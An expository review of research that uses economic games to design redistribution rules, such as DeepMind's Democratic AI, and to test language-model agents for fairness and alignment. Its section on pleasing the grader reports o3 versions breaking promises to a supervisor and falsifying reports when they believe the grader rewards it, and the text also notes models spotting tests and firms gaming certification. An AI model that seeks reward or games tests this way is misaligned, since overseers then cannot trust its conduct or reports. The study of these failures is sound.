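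*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a later review by several of the researchers behind Democratic AI, notes that the planner's tax rates exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. Low earners can still gain, because everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. But Tacchetti and colleagues warn that policies based on simulated agents may fail if people respond differently from the agents. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the planner matched Saez's solution in a one-step economy where the best taxes are known, but in more complex economies its ranking against other tax systems depends on how one measures welfare.

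### Democratic AI: the game and the rival rules

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), mostly at the AI company DeepMind, used people's votes instead of a welfare formula. They trained a neural network to divide money in a way that players would vote for.

Four people play a public goods game for ten rounds. One player, the "head", receives 10 coins per round. The other three, the "tail" players, all receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. As in Fehr and Gächter's version, the common fund grows by 60%, but here a redistribution rule determines how much each player gets back.

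Koster and colleagues compared their network with three rules based on political philosophy:

- The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally.
- The libertarian rule returns 1.6 times what each player contributed.
- The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the share of their endowment that they contributed, so it holds them responsible for their choices but not for their starting position.

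For example, suppose that the head contributes 5 of 10 coins and the tail players contribute 4, 2 and 0 of their 4 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows:

| Player | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, gave 5 of 10 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Tail, gave 4 of 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Tail, gave 2 of 4 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
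| Tail, gave 0 of 4 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal division, players free-ride and contributions fall. The libertarian rule encourages everyone to contribute but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head in this example gets back less than they put in. In a first experiment with 756 people, only tail players learned to contribute more under this rule.

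### Training the rule

Training directly on live players would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues built simulated ones:

1. They collected data from about 4,000 people who played the game under various rules.
2. They trained neural networks to predict a player's next contribution from the game so far. These networks served as virtual players.
3. They gave the virtual players a formula for voting. Each one added up its payouts over a game, divided by its endowment, and compared the results under two rules. If one rule paid it an extra amount equal to one round's endowment, it voted for that rule about 80% of the time.
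4. They trained the redistribution network to win as many virtual votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among simpler rules.
5. They tested the network with new groups of people, then used the new data to improve the virtual players and trained again.

The final network took only the current round's endowments and contributions as input. It therefore could not penalise a player for what they did in earlier rounds, and Koster and colleagues could plot its whole policy on a chart.

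The trained rule was broadly liberal egalitarian. It compensated players for a small endowment by rewarding the share of it they gave, not the number of coins. But it was much harsher on free riders than a strictly liberal egalitarian rule, and returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their endowment.

### How people voted

In the main test, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under one of its rivals, in varying order. They then voted on which rule to use in a final paid game. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

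The trained rule won 66% of votes against strict egalitarian, 61% against libertarian and 55% against liberal egalitarian. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), lists its share of the vote for each set of endowments:

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% |
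| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% |

The published paper combines the first two rows of the last column into a single figure of 47% and reports no reliable difference between the rules under high inequality. When the rows are separated, they show that the most unequal groups mostly voted for the liberal egalitarian rule. The trained rule narrowly beat it overall, largely because of votes from groups in which everyone started with the same amount.

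Koster and colleagues trained a second network on simulated players that maximised their own earnings. In groups with unequal endowments, it paid the tail players and neglected the head player. Human head players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Of 736 people, 57% preferred the network trained on humanlike players. The two networks did about equally well when endowments were equal.

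The network's rule won 62% of the votes against human referees. Koster and colleagues trained the referees, 61 former players, for up to an hour and paid them £2 per vote to divide the fund in groups with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The referees gave too little to players who started with 4 coins and contributed most of them. They had also practised on only a few games, while the network had trained on millions.

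### Sharing a common resource

In the next study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) went back to optimising a formula. They trained a planner to maximise the players' total earnings, then asked players what they thought of it.

Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units, the most it can hold. Each round, the planner gives each player some units from the pool. Players keep as many as they like and return the rest, which grow by 40%. The game ends if the pool runs out.

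Simple rules worked badly with people. When everyone got equal amounts, players kept too much and the pool usually collapsed. When players got amounts in proportion to what they had just returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but none of those games ended with all four players still in.

The planner, which had trained on virtual players, produced about 150% more earnings than the proportional rule. It also produced a lower Gini coefficient, just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4, although its training had not rewarded equality. It typically excluded free riders for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was full.

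The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour. It mixes equal and proportional shares, giving equal shares a weight of (pool/200)²². The weight is about 10% when the pool holds 180 units and 57% when it holds 195, so shares stay mostly proportional until the pool has nearly recovered. In a direct comparison, a retrained planner earned the players more, but the simple rule divided the earnings more equally. Players rated the rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play with it again.

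Total earnings were therefore a poor guide to which rule people preferred. Why they preferred the simple rule is less clear, because the researchers explained to players how that rule worked but told those with the planner only that the planner aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may have liked the explanation as much as the more equal shares.

### Does a majority vote reveal what is fair?

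Koster and colleagues argue that voting spares AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from choosing an objective themselves. But people may vote for a rule for reasons other than fairness. In a survey after the vote, by far the best predictor of someone's choice was which rule they thought would be better for them individually. Opinions about fairness also predicted votes, and Koster and colleagues conclude that people voted mostly, but not only, out of self-interest.

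The training signal was even narrower, because the virtual voters' choices depended only on their own payouts. A sense of fairness could influence the trained rule only through how the virtual players contributed, which they had learned from people.

Real players also knew whether they were rich or poor when they voted. A vote held before anyone received an endowment would be better evidence of what people consider fair, although cautious people might then favour equality to protect themselves in case they turned out to be poor.

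Majority voting can also harm minorities, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that this is less of a problem in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as in real economies. They add that designers could build protections for minorities into the training objective, as democracies do through laws. But someone would have to choose those protections, and voting was supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

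Their game also gives its minority unusual protection. The head player has the most coins to contribute, so a rule that treats that player badly soon leaves less to hand out. A poor minority would have little to withhold, so a rule could win three votes out of four by ignoring it.

The result also depends on who votes. All the participants were online workers in the UK and the US, and Henrich and colleagues' experiments suggest that people elsewhere might vote differently. Tacchetti and colleagues agree that researchers must decide whom to sample and how to combine the votes. They suggest choosing affected groups carefully, using better voting rules, or selecting voters by lot.

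The trained rule's share of the vote ranged from 55% to 66% depending on its opponent, and the researchers chose the opponents. A later method, HCMD-zero, avoids relying on chosen opponents by starting with a random rule. People vote between two games played under the current rule, and their votes train a slightly better one. After about seven rounds, the resulting rule beat strong rules designed by people. Participants in the original study also did not know that one of the referees was an AI system. Koster and colleagues concede that players might have preferred a human referee if they had known.

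In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Saetra and colleagues (2022) object to the name Democratic AI and describe the method as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. Koster and colleagues had already said they were proposing a research method, not government by AI, and that elected people should decide whether to adopt any rule it produces. Tacchetti and colleagues go further and accept that training on votes captures only a limited form of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representatives.

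They also warn that people who know that their choices will train a rule may try to manipulate it. The voting procedure in the original experiment gave players no reason to misstate their preference between two existing rules, but it would not stop a group of voters from behaving strategically to influence the next rule.

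## What such simulations can show about alignment

Suppose that an agent splits money evenly in an ultimatum game. Its designer might conclude that the agent is aligned, meaning that it will do what its owner and the people it affects would want. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The game measures a preference for fairness, and not something else that leads to the same choices.
2. The preference stays the same when unimportant details change.
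3. It carries over from the game to real tasks.
4. The people who serve as the benchmark are the right standard.

Even if each of the four claims independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%.

### Models as simulated participants

Economists also have a use for these games that does not depend on alignment. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposes using language models as simulated participants. A researcher gives a model a role and a situation, then uses its choices to develop ideas about how people would behave. Simulations are so cheap that a researcher can try hundreds of variations before paying anyone to take part, but Horton and colleagues still want experiments with people to confirm the results.

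In the 2026 version of their paper, Horton and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model on dictator games from Charness and Rabin's experiments. The dictator chooses between two fixed divisions, such as keeping 600 and giving 400, or keeping 300 and giving 700. Without further instructions, the models chose quite differently from people. When told to care only about equality, the total payoff or their own payoff, the models mostly complied.

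Horton and colleagues then looked for the mixture of these three characters that best matched people's choices in six games. For GPT-4o, it was 53% selfish, 37% concerned with the total and 10% concerned with equality. For the other three models, the best mixture contained no equality-minded characters. The mixtures also had a lower average squared error than the plain models (0.094 versus 0.182) in two-stage games that Horton and colleagues had not used to choose them.

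A model that simulates people well is not necessarily a good agent. For all four models, the most humanlike mixture was more than half selfish, which few owners would want in an agent that handles other people's money. And since each model could play any of the three characters on request, a model's fair choice may only reflect the role its prompt suggested.

### Governing AI with economic games

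Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, do want to use the games to judge AI systems. They propose using each game twice, first to measure a model's preferences and then to train it:

1. Choose games that resemble the job, such as repeated price setting for a sales agent or a trust game for an agent that manages savings.
2. Vary the payoffs and roles, and estimate weights such as α, β and κ from the model's choices and beliefs.
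3. Compare the weights with those of people and other models, and decide which weights the job requires.
4. Use the formula to write training examples, and fine-tune the model on them.
5. Test the trained model on new payoffs, safety benchmarks and simulated markets.
6. Certify it for a particular set-up, including the model version, system prompt, tools and decisions it may make. If any of these changes, the model needs a new test.

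Developers that passed such tests and disclosed how they train their models would gain some legal protection if a model later caused harm. A stricter version would require insurance for high-impact systems, to give insurers a reason to demand certificates.

Most safety benchmarks test how one model answers one user, such as whether it refuses a harmful request. Chen and colleagues point out that a model that is harmless in a chat can be harmful as one of several sellers, because two polite pricing agents may still keep prices high. A game includes the other parties, and the evaluator knows every payoff, so they can calculate what a selfish or an altruistic agent would do and change one payoff at a time. Unlike a refusal rate, which only describes the requests in the benchmark, a formula fitted to the agent's choices predicts what it will choose at untested payoffs, and further tests can prove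 the formula wrong.

The measurements are not yet reliable enough to certify a model. Chen and his two colleagues all took part in Lu and colleagues' work, which they use as their proof of concept. They report an α of 0.18 for GPT-4o, close to the human estimate of 0.16. The 2026 version of Lu and colleagues' paper reports 0.04. Both figures for GPT-4o come from 50 runs of the same 18 games, so whether it passed a test of "humanlike α" would depend on which analysis the auditor used.

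Chen and colleagues also expect some firms to cheat by adding software that recognises famous games and plays them fairly. They suggest drawing the test games from a huge number of possible payoffs and descriptions, and checking whether the model's choices respond to the payoffs at all. This would catch such software, but not a model that recognises tests in general and infers what the evaluator hopes to see.

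### Fairness or pleasing the grader?

A model rewarded for equal splits can learn at least two policies. One is to split equally. The other is to predict what the grader (whatever scores the model's answers) rewards, and do that. As long as the grader rewards equal splits, both policies produce the same choices and the same reward, so training does not favour the first. They differ only when the model predicts that the grader rewards something else or that nobody is grading.

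Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second policy reward-seeking and describe a way to detect it. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

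Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they needed it to finish a programming task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
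| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the late version, the first copy was far less honest than the other, though it would have been the more honest one if the model had followed its developer's wishes. The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, had the same pattern. The models also sided increasingly with the grader in tests of coding style, but their behavior in conflicts between users and leadership changed little, so the late version had not just become more responsive to invented documents in general.

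Højmark and colleagues studied one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks and never on economic games. Their results do not show that the agents in earlier sections were pleasing a grader. By their definition, a reward-seeker must represent the grader in some way, and Hughes and colleagues' gridworld agents had no apparent reason to do so. The small Gemma model that Tennant and colleagues trained seems to have learned something simpler, such as favouring the word "action1". Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to copy examples, so that step involved no reward.

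The results matter more for large models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning. If such a model shares its money in a dictator game, it may be acting on a preference for fair outcomes or on a prediction that a fair answer will score well. Running more dictator games would not show which explanation is right. Selfish play is ambiguous too, because a model that treats the game as a reasoning test could give the textbook selfish answer to score well.

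A researcher could adapt the method by teaching one copy that the grader rewards profit and the owner wants fairness, teaching another the reverse, and having both play. Stating the conflict in the prompt would be easier but less reliable. When Højmark and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code in the style users preferred.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* recommends that researchers infer a preference and then test it, since neither a single choice nor a questionnaire answer reveals it directly.

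### Is the preference stable?

The comparisons with people showed that a small change to a prompt can make a selfish model generous. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, measured how much this sensitivity limits predictions of a model's behavior. They described each of seven games in 40 ways without changing the payoffs. They fitted a simple formula to a model's choices under some of the descriptions, then compared its predictions for another description with those of a formula fitted directly to that description. The score is 0 if the two formulas predict equally well by any standard, and 1 if the difference is as large as possible.

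The average score was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, 0.46 for public goods games, 0.48 for ultimatum games and about 0.53 for dictator and trust games. Results from one description were therefore least informative about results from another in the games that researchers use to measure fairness and cooperation.

These scores describe the worst case, so 0.53 does not mean that half of the choices changed. On average, knowing which description a model had read explained only an extra 3% to 8% of the variation in its choices. Most of the models were also small or old, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-R1 did better than most, but Dong and colleagues report results for it in only three games, none of which is about sharing money.

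Dong and colleagues argue that an aligned agent responds only to what affects its evaluator's payoff. Their test assumes that the evaluator doesn't care how the situation is described, but people may well want an agent to treat a colleague differently from a rival firm even when the sums of money are the same. A fairer test would change only details that people agree are irrelevant.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tried to do this with three workplace dilemmas. In one, an agent that monitors a chemical plant detects a leak, but its instructions tell it to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent may sell an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial company asks how it uses their data, and the agent can answer directly or just link to the privacy policy. Libert and colleagues did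 not decide which choice was right. They argue that any aligned agent has to meet four conditions first:

- Rewording the situation does not change its choice.
- As the stakes rise, its choice may change, but it does not switch back and forth.
- It usually makes the same choice when it receives the same prompt again.
- If everyone involved prefers one option and the rules allow it, the agent chooses that option.

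They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 from 2026 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, with five wordings and five levels of stakes for each dilemma. None met all four conditions in all three dilemmas. For eight of the nine models, rewording changed the rate of a particular action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one case. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest change was 99 points. Success in one dilemma did not predict success in another. On a combined score from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the privacy question.

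Libert and colleagues conclude that agents based on language models are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned. Three dilemmas are not enough to support that conclusion. The 99-point change is the largest of many comparisons and comes from a dilemma where both options were defensible, so a model could switch between them without doing anything clearly wrong. Libert and colleagues also did not give people the same prompts, so it is unclear how consistent a person's answers would be.

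Failures in the cases with an agreed answer are more serious. In the privacy dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the option that everyone preferred only about 72% of the time. It sometimes insisted on giving details from internal documents after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors. Its combined score of 0.81 was still the highest of any model in that dilemma, because it met the other conditions almost perfectly. Readers of a certificate that reported only the combined score would not see these failures.

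### From neutral games to moral conflicts

In a real task, the choice that pays best may involve breaking a contract or harming someone outside the deal. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) added such conflicts to repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. In one version, two AI companies decide each month whether to train their models on data that violates users' privacy. If both respect privacy, they share the new users equally. If only one violates it, that company gets 75% of them. If both do, the resulting scandal reduces the total number of new users. The other versions involve reporting income honestly to a business partner and making a cleaning product without harming the environment.

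Backmann and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 against partners that always cooperated or always defected. The table shows how much some of the models cooperated, with partial contributions to a public good counted in proportion:

| Model | Neutral games | Games with a moral context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
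| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The models that cooperated least in the neutral games also cooperated least when there was a moral conflict. But the neutral games did not predict how much a model would cooperate in a moral conflict. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini all cooperated about 20% of the time in the neutral games, but their rates differed by up to 21 percentage points once the games had a moral context.

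All nine models cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early. For most models, cooperation was highest in the version about honest reporting, where cheating hurts the other player, and lowest in the version about privacy, where it hurts the companies' users. An ordinary two-player game can't measure concern for people like these users, because they have no payoff in it, so an agent could have exactly the α and β its designer wanted and still ignore such people.

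Backmann and colleagues count all cooperation as moral, even with a partner that always defects. Half the partners always defected, so an agent that copied its partner would score around 50%, well below GPT-4o, although many people cooperate conditionally in this way. GPT-4o mini scored high but sacrificed its own payoff, which fell below the minimum for staying in the game in 48% of the rounds where that was possible. Its owner might reasonably prefer a less generous agent. No people played these games, so the scores cannot show which model was most humanlike.

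Rewording had little effect here, changing cooperation by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by an average of 1.8 points across three new wordings of two set-ups. This test was much smaller than that of Libert and colleagues, and its result is an average instead of the largest change, but it suggests that instability depends on the task as well as the model.

There is still little evidence that training on games improves behaviour elsewhere. Chen and colleagues say that the version of GPT-4o that better resisted jailbreaks was the one trained on homo moralis, a detail Lu and colleagues omit. Without a control model, the cause is still unclear.

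### Whose behaviour, and whose approval?

The "human benchmark of 0.24" that Chen and colleagues use for β comes from van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment at one Dutch university, and the estimate depends on what the analysis assumes about risk.

A larger and more varied sample would improve the estimate, but it would still describe what people do, which they do not always approve of. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the UK how socially appropriate it was to give each possible share of £10 in a dictator game. Half judged decisions made by a person, and the rest judged decisions made by a language model on a person's behalf.

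Both groups rated an even split as the most appropriate choice, although people in dictator games give only about 28% on average. An agent that matched average behaviour would therefore give much less than people consider appropriate.

Eight of the eleven possible divisions also seemed less appropriate when a model chose them, including the even split, which scored about 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. That difference is less than a third of the step between "somewhat" and "very" appropriate, but it suggests that some people object to a model making the decision at all, and training the model to choose a better split would not remove that objection.

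In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. Overall, their ratings did not differ significantly between a model and a person rejecting an offer on someone's behalf. They found it more appropriate for a person to reject a model's offer than another person's, but the difference was clear only for offers of more than half the total, so it does not reflect stricter demands for fairness from machines.

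These ratings measure what people think others consider appropriate, because participants earned a bonus for giving the most common answer. They do not measure what participants would want from their own agent. Someone who approves of even splits may still prefer an agent that bargains hard for them.

The choice of benchmark is a moral and political decision. Horton and colleagues give the example of a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, which 82% of respondents called unfair in a 1980s survey of Canadians. When the researchers had GPT-4 answer as people with different political views, its left-wing characters always called the increase unfair, while its conservative and libertarian ones were more accepting. If real opinions divide in the same way, a pricing agent cannot satisfy everyone. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public safety board could set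 different standards for different jobs. This would make the choice visible, but the board would still have to decide whose views count.

### A validation plan for one agent

Suppose a publisher wants a language model to negotiate fees with freelance translators. For a typical job, the publisher would pay up to £300 and the translator would accept £200, so they have £100 to divide. Before any tests, the publisher specifies that the agent should leave the translator between £40 and £60 of this, keep its promises and not let anyone exploit it. The developer fine-tunes the model on ultimatum games and estimates its β at 0.6. Evaluators then test this version alongside the original model.

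The evaluators use the estimated β to predict choices in games the agent was not trained on. With a β of 0.6, the agent should give half in a dictator game. In a four-player public goods game that pays each player 0.5 per token contributed, it should contribute if the others do, because 0.5 + 0.6 is more than 1. If these predictions fail, the estimate describes only the ultimatum game.

**Changed payoffs.** The evaluators reduce the payment per token to 0.3. The sum is now 0.9, so the agent should stop contributing. At 0.2, each token contributed earns the group only 0.8, so contributing loses money overall. An agent that contributes in all three versions has probably learned to choose whatever sounds cooperative. The evaluators repeat each version in ten wordings that a separate group of people has judged equivalent, and report the largest difference as well as the average.

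Evaluators test the agent against exploitative partners by having it negotiate repeatedly with one that always demands everything, one that breaks its promises, and a model trained to exploit it, like the small Qwen model in Piche and colleagues' experiments. The agent should stop making concessions to these partners but resume if they start to keep their word. The evaluators also make two copies of the agent, one that believes the grader rewards profit and one that believes it rewards fairness. If the copies make very different offers, the agent's fairness depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

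One group of people negotiates with the agent for real money, and another group negotiates with other people under the same rules. The evaluators compare how often each group reaches a deal, what the participants earn and whether they would choose the same partner again. Translators, publishers and people with no stake also rate the possible divisions, preferably before they learn which side they will be on. These groups need to be large. Niszczota and Antoniou calculated that they needed about 550 people per group to detect a small difference in ratings across eleven divisions.

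In a realistic test, the original and fine-tuned models draft offers to translators for 200 real jobs, using ordinary emails and contracts. The prompt doesn't mention fairness or a game. Some translators ask for much less than others do for the same work, and in some cases a manager tells the agent to cut costs. An employee checks every offer before it goes out. Before the test, the evaluators record what the game results predict for each model. If the fine-tuned model was fairer in the games but pays inexperienced translators no better than the original does, the publisher should ignore the game scores in deciding whether to use the agent. If the predictions hold, the publisher can let the agent send small offers by itself, repeating the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.
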